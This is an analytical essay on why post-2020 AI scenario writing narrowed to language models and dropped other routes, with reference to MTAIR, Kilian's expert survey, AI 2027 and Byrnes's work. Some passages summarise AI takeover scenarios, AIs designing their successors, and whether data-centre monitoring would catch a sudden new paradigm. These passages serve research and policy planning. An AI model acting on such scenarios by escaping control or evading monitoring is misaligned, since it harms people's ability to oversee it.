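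The evidence so far supports Drexler's account of how AI improves and how companies sell it, but not his expectation that generality would come from combining many narrow systems. Companies instead built general models first and made services out of them, and the same models can run as agents with little extra engineering. This also undermines his plan for security. He hoped the world would have powerful defensive services well before it had to deal with powerful agents, but both now depend on the same models and are likely to improve together.

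## Did these routes disappear from scenario writing after 2020?

Hanson described a future based on emulated brains in 2016, and Drexler described one based on AI services in 2019. Since then, most people who have described 2027 or 2030 in detail have assumed that advanced AI grew out of language models. The other routes appear mainly in works that classify possibilities rather than tell stories about them, often under a vaguer name such as "new paradigm".

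The evidence comes from sixteen works of two kinds. A map sorts the ways AI could develop. A set of futures describes what the world would be like, usually in or up to a stated year. Each work gets one of four codes for its treatment of the technical route:

- **Axis:** the authors compare several routes and consider what would follow from each.
- **Branch:** they develop at least one alternative without comparing the full range.
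- **Passing mention:** they name an alternative, or say that AI may need new methods, and move on.
- **None:** nothing in the way they organise their futures depends on the route.

### Before 2020

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists five paths to a mind far beyond ours: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. Eth considered only three paths in 2017, but also worked out which technologies each needs. AI designed from scratch needs computing hardware and AI research, while brain-like AI needs hardware and neuroscience. Emulation needs both too, and probably more hardware. Bostrom and Eth could therefore ask which research would bring each kind of machine closer.

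The physicist Max Tegmark took less interest in uploading as a route to superintelligence, even before language models were prominent. His popular book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen futures after superintelligence, which differ mainly in who is in control. In one the AI rules as a benevolent dictator, and in another people keep it as an "enslaved god". Uploaded minds live alongside humans in some of these futures, but it makes little difference whether the superintelligence itself began as an upload.

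### From 2020 on

*AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, included two of the older routes, Hanson's ems and Drexler's CAIS. It gave them as examples of an "ecology" perspective, in which many kinds of AI system coexist, some like agents and others more like services or companies. Dafoe contrasted this perspective with the idea of a single superintelligent agent. He also described a third perspective, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

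In *Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke and Samuel Dylan Martin sorted stories in which AI escapes human control by how fast it happens, how many systems are involved and how the systems' goals go wrong. In the "brain in a box" scenario, a single AI agent rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In slower scenarios, many systems gradually take over the running of the economy. Clarke and Martin left open what kind of AI the "brain in a box" would be. It needn't resemble a brain, and an emulation would fit the story badly if Eth is right that emulations would be slow to improve themselves. Byrnes later used the same phrase in the full title of *Foom & Doom 1* and said what kind of AI he had in mind.

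Two models published after 2020 include the route to advanced AI as one of their variables. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises the first, whose section on routes had appeared in 2021. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey built the second from a survey and describe it in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Later accounts of the routes to advanced AI centre on language models. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, expect progress from larger language models, from new techniques that combine with them, and from better chips, data, networks and energy. In *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND's researchers doubt that ever-larger language models will be enough and want the United States to fund a portfolio that includes neural networks with built-in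 physics and brain-inspired computing, according to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025). But they present these as supplements to language models.

The route is much less visible in works that describe a particular year. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technology, ran a worldbuilding contest set in 2045. Entrants had to assume that artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years and that the world was not a dystopia, but they could decide where the AI had come from. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) extrapolates from OpenAI's GPT models to human-level AI around 2027. *AI 2027* (2025) also starts from language models, and in its story AI agents help to discover new learning methods.

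Governments and international bodies have mostly varied the speed of AI progress and its social effects in their scenarios. The Government Office for Science built its 2026 scenarios from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, lost jobs and cooperation between countries. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses two, the advance of AI and the readiness of workers. Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants to the OECD's four speeds, including "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The variants differ in what AI can do, not in how it works, although these two names refer to weaknesses that another route might fix. They also report a disputed view that today's systems will reach a ceiling and that going further would take systems that reason more flexibly and learn from less data.

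The main exception is a full scenario about "Tool AI" from the AI Pathways project at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies. In this scenario, people rely on powerful but controllable systems with limited agency.

| Work | Kind | Code | Treatment of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Map | Axis | Compares five paths to superintelligence |
| Eth (2017) | Map | Axis | Compares the safety of three paths |
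| Tegmark (2017) | Futures | Passing mention | Some futures include uploads |
| Dafoe (2020) | Map | Branch | Ems and services illustrate an ecology of AI |
| Clarke and Martin (2021) | Map | None | Sorts takeovers by speed, number of systems and type of failure |
| *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2021–22) | Map | Axis | Models seven methods separately |
| Kilian and colleagues (2022) | Map | Axis | Asks experts to rate three paradigms |
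| Future of Life Institute brief (2022) | Futures, 2045 | None | Leaves the origin of AI to entrants |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Futures, 2027 onwards | None | Extrapolates from language models |
| Maykish and colleagues (2024) | Map | Branch | Combines new techniques with language models |
| RAND, *Charting Multiple Courses* (2025) | Map | Branch | Recommends a portfolio of alternatives |
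| *AI 2027* (2025) | Futures, 2027 onwards | Passing mention | AI agents help discover new methods |
| Foresight Institute (2025) | Futures, to 2035 | Branch | Builds one future on tools with limited agency |
| Government Office for Science (2026) | Futures, 2030 | Passing mention | Suggests a slowdown may call for new architectures |
| Hobbs and colleagues (2026) | Futures, 2030 | Passing mention | Reports doubts about current methods |
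| World Economic Forum (2026) | Futures, 2030 | None | Varies AI progress and workforce readiness |

This is a hand-picked sample of well-known works in English, so it can't show what share of all scenarios ignores the alternatives. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* is not in the table because it argues for one forecast instead of comparing futures, but a looser rule would have included it as a detailed branch from 2025. Some of the works share authors. Eth, Clarke and Martin all worked on MTAIR, so its coverage of routes partly continues Eth's.

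The codes also involve judgement. They depend on how the authors organised their main futures, and a sentence in an annex could change a code from "none" to "passing mention". A strict reader might code Foresight's scenario as "none", because a tool with limited agency could still be a language model.

### How MTAIR treats the routes

MTAIR was meant to show how disagreements about AI risk depend on one another. Its model estimates when machines, individually or collectively, will be able to do almost all the economically important mental work that people do. Because machines can meet this standard collectively, the model allows for a world of AI services.

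The model covers seven methods: artificial evolution, current deep learning with ordinary improvements, a hybrid of statistical and symbolic AI, designs that borrow from cognitive science, brain emulation or simulation, brain-like AI, and a residual category of methods nobody has proposed yet. In general, a method succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready. If these dates are H and S for each method, the arrival date is

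T = min[max(H₁, S₁), max(H₂, S₂), …].

Each method is ready once both of its requirements are met, and the first method to be ready sets the date. The following dates are invented.

| Method | Hardware ready | Software or data ready | Method succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current deep learning | 2030 | 2038 | 2038 |
| Statistical-symbolic hybrid | 2032 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Brain-like AI | 2029 | 2050 | 2050 |
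| Brain emulation | 2040 | 2065 | 2065 |

Here advanced AI arrives in 2038 through deep learning. If the right training data turns out to be unavailable until 2060, it arrives in 2045 instead, through the hybrid. A writer who had considered only deep learning would have postponed advanced AI by 22 years instead of seven and described the wrong kind of machine. The kind of machine affects later parts of the model, including which safety research is needed and whether a few organisations or many will control the technology.

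Taking the earliest date can mislead because, if the estimates contain independent errors, the method that appears to finish first is likely to have a date that is too early by chance. Taking the later date when there are two requirements has the opposite bias, toward a date that is too late. MTAIR acknowledges both biases and says it is unclear which is larger. It also combines the result with estimates that aren't based on specific methods, such as extrapolations from the pace of automation.

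It matters a great deal whether the methods are independent. If each of the seven had a 10 per cent chance of success by 2040, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 per cent.

If the methods all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 10 per cent. The true figure is presumably in between, because the methods share computers and scientific knowledge. For example, the model derives the hybrid's hardware needs from those of deep learning.

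Brain-like AI and emulation are linked even more closely. One question in MTAIR is whether brain-like AI lies on the way to emulation. If it does, then in the model researchers learn enough neuroscience for brain-like AI before they learn enough for emulation, which is the order that worried Bostrom and Eth. But the brain may be so interconnected that almost any large change to its design makes it work worse. In that case a partial copy would be of little use, and emulation might come first. Unlike brain-like AI, emulation in the model also requires that people be willing to fund and permit it, and they might refuse because many find the idea disturbing.

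Even here, deep learning gets much more attention than most of its rivals. MTAIR estimates deep learning's computing needs from five separate starting points, including the computation in a human childhood and the size of the human genome, but the authors say they don't know how best to model the software for a hybrid. They assume it is less likely to be feasible the more one believes Sutton's "bitter lesson", and ask readers for better ideas.

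They estimate the residual category from history. Researchers came up with about six plausible methods in the 65 years after 1956, or roughly a 9 per cent chance of a new one each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more within a decade would be about 60 per cent. This is a reasonable way to leave room for surprises, but a scenario writer can't use it to work out what the new method would be like.

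Methods that fit more than one category are another difficulty. One reader suggested recording human brain activity and training a deep network to predict it, in the hope that the network would learn some of the brain's algorithms. This belongs partly to deep learning and partly to brain-like AI. An MTAIR author replied that it would have to go under "other methods", and that the model didn't handle approaches between categories well.

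### What did Kilian's experts think?

Kilian and colleagues divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of takeoff, the type of developer and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. The paper gives the total as 47, although the options it lists add up to 46. Choosing one condition from each dimension produces

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

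possible futures.

One of the dimensions is the AI paradigm. Under "current paradigm", existing machine learning scales up to advanced AI. Under "new approach", advanced AI requires something entirely different. Under "hybrid", existing methods are on the right track but need additional ones. *Definitions for Conditions*, a matching sheet, calls this option "current paradigm plus".

The researchers recruited people from universities, AI companies, government and online forums about AI risk, with expertise ranging from basic to professional. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. A higher impact rating means a greater threat to security and stability. The table gives the average ratings for the paradigms and some related conditions.

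| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm: current | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Paradigm: hybrid | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Paradigm: new approach | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Accelerant: more efficient use of existing computers | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Accelerant: new insight | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Accelerant: embodiment or new data | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Capability: AI ecology | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Capability: human-level general AI | 0.51 | 0.74 |

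Participants rated the hybrid as the most likely paradigm, and only three conditions in the survey received higher likelihood ratings. They also rated an entirely new approach as more likely than the current paradigm. Because they judged each condition separately, the ratings for the three paradigms add up to 1.82 and can't be read as probabilities of competing outcomes. The result therefore doesn't show that 60 per cent of experts expected a new paradigm, or that such a paradigm had a 60 per cent chance.

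The hybrid rating is also weak evidence for the alternatives to language models. A language model that is trained with extensive reinforcement learning, keeps notes and runs programs could easily count as current methods plus something else. Someone who chose the hybrid in 2022 might reasonably say they had today's agents in mind.

Participants considered the current paradigm more than twice as dangerous as a new one. They may have assumed that a new approach would take longer and leave more time to prepare, since they also gave late arrival a low impact. Yet they gave a high impact, 0.71, to a new algorithm or paradigm that suddenly makes far better use of existing computers, which is close to what Byrnes fears. The lower score for "new approach" therefore probably depends on the wording, and it doesn't show that experts thought new paradigms were safe.

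Kilian and colleagues then paired conditions from different dimensions and averaged their ratings. A fast takeoff had a likelihood of 0.45, so pairing it with a new approach gives

(0.60 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.525.

This would be the same whether new approaches usually cause fast takeoffs or usually prevent them. The researchers looked for links between dimensions separately, by correlating the ratings, and found that the paradigm was less closely related to some other dimensions than they might have expected. Their method is good at generating combinations that people might overlook, but it can't explain how a particular machine would make one combination more plausible than another, which a story about that machine would have to do.

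### Did only the stories lose the routes?

Of the six maps published from 2020 on, five treat the route as an axis or develop a branch. Of the seven sets of futures, only Foresight's does. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it supports the idea that the routes stayed in maps but disappeared from dated stories.

But four of the six maps appeared between 2020 and 2022, whereas six of the seven sets of futures appeared in 2024 or later. The apparent effect of document type may therefore be partly an effect of date. The two later maps, by Maykish and colleagues and by RAND, still discuss alternatives, but neither gives them the independence they have in MTAIR. However, the Future of Life Institute had already left the route out of its brief in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

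Using a systematic method doesn't by itself keep these routes in scenarios either. The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 using morphological analysis, the technique that Kilian and colleagues used. It combined the two extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways and removed the implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the final five. No technical route could reach the final set because the technical route was never one of the uncertainties. Adding it as a sixth, with three options, would have raised the number of combinations to 96. The Office reviewed its list for the 2026 edition, decided that it still captured the main uncertainties, and made job losses a separate item.

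The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also used morphological analysis to develop five scenarios about advanced AI. These include a plateau in capabilities, the growing power of companies, competition between states and a rapid takeoff by self-improving systems. They differ mainly in the pace of progress and the concentration of power.

Some recent work treats the choice of technique as a question of how fast algorithms improve. Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, consider one future in which new algorithms can't use extra data efficiently, so small systems dominate, and another in which they can, so models keep growing. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, examine whether shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms would block human-level AI, and think it could plausibly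 arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. This is a sensible way to estimate a date, but the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show whether the result will be a copied person, a robot or a market of services.

Research policy has kept a wider range of routes than scenario writing has. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* reports that China directs significant resources to other routes to general AI, alongside its large effort on language models. Scenarios that omit these routes therefore leave out research that a major government is funding.

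### A label without a story

The routes have fared very differently, and services have done best. They became part of Dafoe's ecology, and Kilian's participants rated an "AI ecology" as both more likely and less dangerous than human-level general AI. *Definitions for Conditions* cites CAIS in its corresponding option, a mix of agents and services that are superhuman only in their own fields. Foresight's tools are closely related. This route was probably the easiest to keep because language models can run the services, as Drexler came to accept.

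Emulation has come closest to disappearing. MTAIR gives it a detailed chain of requirements, from scanning to social acceptance, but *Definitions for Conditions* doesn't mention it. Parts of the other routes still appear. Kilian's survey lists neuroscience as one example of a possible new insight, and experience with a body as something that might speed AI up. Maykish and colleagues list program synthesis among the techniques that will combine with language models, and brain-inspired computing among the improvements to hardware. They also describe a planner that uses a language model as its world model, which is nearly the reverse of what LeCun proposes.

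The term "new paradigm" has lasted better than most of these specific ideas, partly because it is so broad. Kilian's definition covers new architectures, a fundamental insight into intelligence and "system two reasoning", which is slow, deliberate thought. By 2024, language models had begun to reason step by step before answering. Maykish and colleagues called OpenAI's use of extra computing time for this "a new paradigm", so a term that had meant an alternative to current methods could now also describe an improvement to a language model.

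People need more than a label to plan for a route. The British scenarios, for example, don't explain who would build their new architectures, what they would cost or how they might fail. Foresight, however, gave each of its futures a timeline, enabling conditions and trade-offs. Its launch post says that it chose futures that are "often mentioned hypothetically, but rarely visualized in practical detail". Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* adds that it worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about important milestones, so people can check whether the world is moving towards either future. None of the other dated futures in the sample does this for an emulated brain, a brain-like learner, a world-model agent or a neurosymbolic system.

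## Why did scenario writers stop using these routes?

Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. If he is right, most of the people likely to write a scenario about advanced AI agree on how it will arrive. At least five things could have produced this agreement. Language models succeeded while rival methods didn't. Forecasters began to expect advanced AI sooner. Measured trends made it easier to put dates on the events in language-model stories. Writers started to treat other methods as something language models would invent. Some of the people and institutions that had studied the other routes moved on or closed.

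### What people have said about themselves

Byrnes's figure doesn't come from a survey. He says the group includes nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several policy institutes. He also describes opening the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and scrolling through 20 posts before he found one that didn't depend on language models. If a fraction q of posts dealt with something else, the chance of 20 language-model posts in a row would be

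(1 − q)^20,

which is 36 per cent if q is 5 per cent and 12 per cent if q is 10 per cent. His experience therefore fits his guess, but it would also fit a forum with twice as many exceptions.

His more useful observation is that many of these people readily agree that AI methods might change a great deal before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't. This could be why the routes lasted longer in maps than in dated stories. Drawing a map requires asking which methods might work, whereas people writing stories about 2030 mostly ask about jobs, wars and laws.

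One reader of the essay similarly admitted that so many people were discussing the dangers of language models that "I forgot to think about the case of non-LLM AGI". The reader had also assumed that if language models stalled, the world would have more time. This is direct evidence that someone can stop considering the alternatives without deciding to, but it comes from one reader, who may never have written a scenario. Most of the evidence for the five explanations is indirect and comes from what writers published and when.

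### Did language models simply win?

The routes that language models could take over lasted best, as we would expect if the success of language models drove out the others. AI services survived in scenarios because language models can provide them, while brain emulation, which still has no working example, almost disappeared.

The timing fits less well. The Future of Life Institute left the route out of its contest brief in 2022, before ChatGPT. That year, participants in Kilian's survey still rated an entirely new approach as more likely than the current paradigm. Even in 2025, most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough. Scenario writers therefore seem to have narrowed their stories without waiting for AI researchers to agree.

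The success of language models also gave writers something to show their readers. Byrnes imagines campaigners defending their focus on language models by saying that they had warned about future AI in general terms for decades, and hardly anyone listened until they could point to a machine that people had used. A scenario writer who wants a minister's attention has the same incentive to focus on language models. But because Byrnes imagined this defence, it is only evidence that the motive is plausible, and doesn't establish what anyone did.

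The success of language models is a good reason to include them in most scenarios, but a weaker reason to leave everything else out, because the leading method in AI has changed quickly before. Byrnes points out that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, and that large language models didn't exist in 2018, only five years before the release of GPT-4. A scenario starting in 2011 that considered only the leading methods of the time would have missed deep learning, the technology behind almost all the AI progress that followed.

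### Did the deadline get too close?

A writer who expects advanced AI by 2030 has good reason to ignore human brain emulation, because it almost certainly can't arrive by then. If writers dropped the slow routes because they expect advanced AI soon, those routes should still appear in stories about later decades. The evidence is thin because few recent stories are set that far ahead, but the 2022 contest was about the year 2045, and entrants still weren't asked in the brief which route led to advanced AI.

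Some strategists leave out distant technologies on purpose. In a method called nearcasting, they ask how people should handle transformative AI if it arrives in a world much like today's. This question is easier to answer because they don't have to guess what institutions or safety techniques will exist decades from now. One version also assumes that developers will build transformative AI soon, with methods like those they already use, which excludes most other routes from the start.

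Short deadlines are hard to separate from the success of language models. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that this success is the only reason people expect advanced AI so soon. That is probably too strong, since cheaper computing would have shortened some forecasts anyway. But the success of language models did bring forecasts closer, and the earlier dates then ruled out emulation.

A close deadline also can't justify leaving out every alternative, since world-model agents and neurosymbolic systems already exist in early forms. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that a brain-like learner was 5 to 25 years away, which means between 2030 and 2050. He complains that many people either expect language models to reach human level within a couple of years or dismiss the whole idea as hype, so nobody is planning for 2045. Governments routinely plan that far ahead for climate change and infrastructure.

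### Were language models easier to put on a calendar?

The forecasts in *AI 2027* rely partly on a trend from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to the scenario, this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

A steady trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete makes it easy to choose a date. If an AI can complete one-hour tasks today, tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, are 11 doublings away. That takes 44 months at four months per doubling, and 77 months at seven. *AI 2027* assumes that the trend will keep speeding up. In its story, AI can complete software tasks that would take a person years, with 80 per cent reliability, by March 2027.

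Their later notes show how easily such dates can change. In July 2025 they reported changes to their model that delayed their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In December they corrected a graph and noted that one forecaster's overall median had been 2030 when the scenario was published. Neither update required changing the story's main assumption, that the AI develops from language models.

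The writers say the project required them to be concrete, and that this taught them more than abstract discussion would have. They don't say they chose language models because there was better data on them, and they had other good reasons to expect language models to lead, so the link between available data and choice of route is an inference.

Emulation provides a test of this inference, because it has a trend too. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has halved roughly every five years since the worm project finished in 1986. At that pace, it would reach $1 in about 2060, and a large government could then afford a human connectome. This is a crude estimate from two points, and better proofreading software could bring the date forward by decades, but a writer could still build a dated story on it. Nobody in the sample did, which suggests that the distant date put writers off more than any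 lack of numbers did.

The lack of numbers better explains why scenario writers leave out Byrnes's learner. He expects the algorithm to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so there may be no useful trend to extend. But missing data can't explain every omission. The World Economic Forum built its four futures from two broad uncertainties, which didn't require a monthly forecast, and still left out the technical route.

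### Will language models invent the alternatives?

A writer who believes that advanced AI needs new methods can still start a scenario with language models, if they expect the models or their users to discover those methods. In *AI 2027*, the clearest example, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to design the next, and features of several other routes appear along the way. The table covers the ending in which the company keeps racing.

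| Date in the story | Development | Related route |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 keeps its thoughts and memories as lists of numbers instead of text | Still a language model |
| September 2027 | Agent-3 uses its knowledge of the human brain and AI algorithms to help create Agent-4, which learns more efficiently | Brain-like learner |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5, with much of the network rewritten as readable code | Neurosymbolic system |
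| Mid-2030 | Robots scan the brains of dead humans and store copies for possible revival | Brain emulation |

AI 2027 describes the step to Agent-5 in the most technical detail. Agent-4 begins by studying tiny neural networks until it understands the algorithms inside them. It finds techniques that also work on larger networks, then uses them to untangle its own circuits. AI 2027 gives two reasons why this would make an AI more capable. Ordinary training improves a network through small adjustments, so the network can get stuck with a clumsy method when a better one would require a large change. Networks also tend to learn complicated rules of thumb where a short, exact procedure would do. For example, a language model is worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator, but a redesigned model could have a calculator built in.

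*AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as "somewhere between a neural net and a traditional computer program" and "arguably a completely new paradigm". If rewritten code supplied most of its general ability, Agent-5 would no longer count as a language model.

But the new paradigm changes little about who holds power in the story. The same company owns it, runs it in the same data centres and continues the same race with China. The amount of computing involved helps to explain why. A note in *AI 2027* estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in 30 years. Agent-4 needs 4,000 times as much to learn the same skills:

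4,000 × 10^24 = 4 × 10^27 operations.

That is 200,000 times Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like learner and 400 times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Byrnes's learner would fall far below that threshold. A government that watches the largest data centres would be watching the right places when the new methods arrive in *AI 2027*, but probably not in Byrnes's scenario.

This way of absorbing other methods is less common in the rest of the sample. Maykish and colleagues, like RAND's researchers, treat new techniques as additions to language models, a milder version of the same idea. Absorption can't explain why some stories never mention new methods.

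The idea also covers only part of what could happen. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if AI reaches human level or fully automates AI research before 2035, there is about a 65 per cent chance that language models will be the key paradigm. He put the chance that superintelligence comes basically from scaling language models at only about 30 per cent. If both figures refer to the same set of futures, there is a 35 per cent chance that language models reach human level and something else then takes over, as in *AI 2027*, and another 35 per cent chance that something else is the key paradigm from the start. Greenblatt warned that he hadn't thought these numbers through and that his 65 per cent could change a lot. Still, he thinks Byrnes is mostly wrong, and he gives the alternatives a much larger share than most scenario sets do.

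### Did the institutions disappear?

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, published both the 2008 emulation roadmap and Drexler's 2019 report on services, so two of the five routes owed much of their early literature to one small organisation. Few other employers would have funded research on brain emulation several decades in advance. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the institute as one of the world's quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes, with a mission to study humanity's biggest questions.

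404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes the institute's closing statement. In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising funds and hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Work on these routes faded after 2020, as we would expect if the decline of the Future of Humanity Institute helped to remove them from scenarios. But language models were improving rapidly in the same years, so the dates alone can't separate the two causes. The institute's closing statement doesn't suggest that the faculty objected to research on emulation or services. Sandberg (2024) calls his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph and warns that it is biased and incomplete. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*,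 he thought that more effort on university politics might have saved the institute.

The Centre for the Governance of AI became independent of the institute and continued after it closed, yet Byrnes includes the centre among the organisations where nearly everyone focuses on language models. If he is right, some of this research community survived but changed its subject. Work on emulation also continued elsewhere, as the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues shows. The institute's closure probably removed a good place to work on unfashionable ideas, but it is the weakest of the five explanations for why those ideas became unfashionable.

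A change in the available work may have mattered more. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* describes how AI safety used to mean theorising or trying to persuade people to care, with little feedback on whether any of it helped. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, says there are now many concrete projects with clear goals. Researchers can test language models, but not a brain-like learner that nobody has built. Karnofsky was discussing careers, not scenarios, but people who work on language models all day will probably imagine a future full of them.

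### Have the routes come back?

Investors and researchers have returned to other methods faster than scenario writers have. The new companies respond to three complaints about language models. Oak Lab's founders object that the models stop learning. AMI Labs, World Labs and Odyssey are trying to build systems that understand physical reality better, and Ndea is trying to build programs that reason reliably.

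New companies don't automatically lead to new scenarios. A founder can raise funds by explaining what a system will do, but a scenario writer also has to work out who will control it and how it might fail. The Foresight Institute worked this out for tools with limited agency, and Byrnes did so for a brain-like learner.

An editor of the forum where Byrnes's essay appeared promoted it to a wider audience and wrote that it had led them to re-evaluate parts of the strategic landscape. *AI 2027* invites readers to write their own branches from wherever they think the story first goes wrong. Someone who agreed with Byrnes could keep the story's companies and politics, then have a small group publish a better learning algorithm before Agent-4 exists. That branch would show which of OpenBrain's advantages depended on its data centres.

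### Should writers restore them?

The argument for restoring a route doesn't require it to be likely. Suppose a new branch costs planners an amount of effort c, has a probability p of coming true, and would save them b if they had prepared for it. It is worth adding if

p × b > c.

Greenblatt puts the probability of something close to Byrnes's basement scenario at about 3 per cent. In that scenario, a small team with little hardware goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. At that probability, preparation is worthwhile only if its benefit, should the scenario happen, is more than 33 times the effort spent. He gives about 10 per cent to a less extreme case, a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research, for which the benefit need only be ten times the effort. He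 thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate such jumps.

Since the possible losses include human extinction, supporters can reasonably say that both branches pass easily, and that their warning signs differ from those of a language-model future. If five scenarios all involve huge data centres, a policy of monitoring data centres may look sound in all of them. A sixth scenario without huge data centres would expose the policy's weakness, even if the planners considered that scenario improbable.

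Critics can reply that b is small, because nobody knows what to do with the warning. Byrnes thinks governments have almost no chance of regulating the small, open experiments he fears. The measures he suggests, such as telling AI companies that they may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, would also help with language models. One reader complained that the essay mixes widely accepted points, such as that AI could become more efficient, with bold claims that rest on Byrnes's intuition. An official asked to prepare for a sudden takeoff on that basis might reasonably want stronger evidence.

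Officials also have limited time to study scenarios. If a group has ten hours for five scenarios, adding a sixth cuts the time for each from two hours to an hour and 40 minutes. That would be a poor use of time if their existing plans would work for the type of AI in the sixth scenario anyway. Greenblatt says most of his own safety work makes no strong assumptions about the type of AI, except that people can train it and that takeoff is fairly slow. On this view, much of the preparation for language models would carry over to a world-model agent or a neurosymbolic system that improved gradually.

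His exception is important because Byrnes doesn't expect a slow takeoff. Writers could partly address the problem by adding a more modest branch, in which someone discovers a much better learning algorithm but it takes several years and a lot of hardware to mature. Officials could then ask who would own a system that kept learning, and which safety tests would still work on it, without first having to accept that someone might build it in a basement.

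Another option is to wait for more evidence. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that if language models haven't automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, people should become much more confident that advanced AI needs a new paradigm. Waiting is reasonable for emulation, since scanning alone would give years of notice. It is much riskier for a brain-like learner, which on Byrnes's view could arrive by the early 2030s and would leave little time to react.
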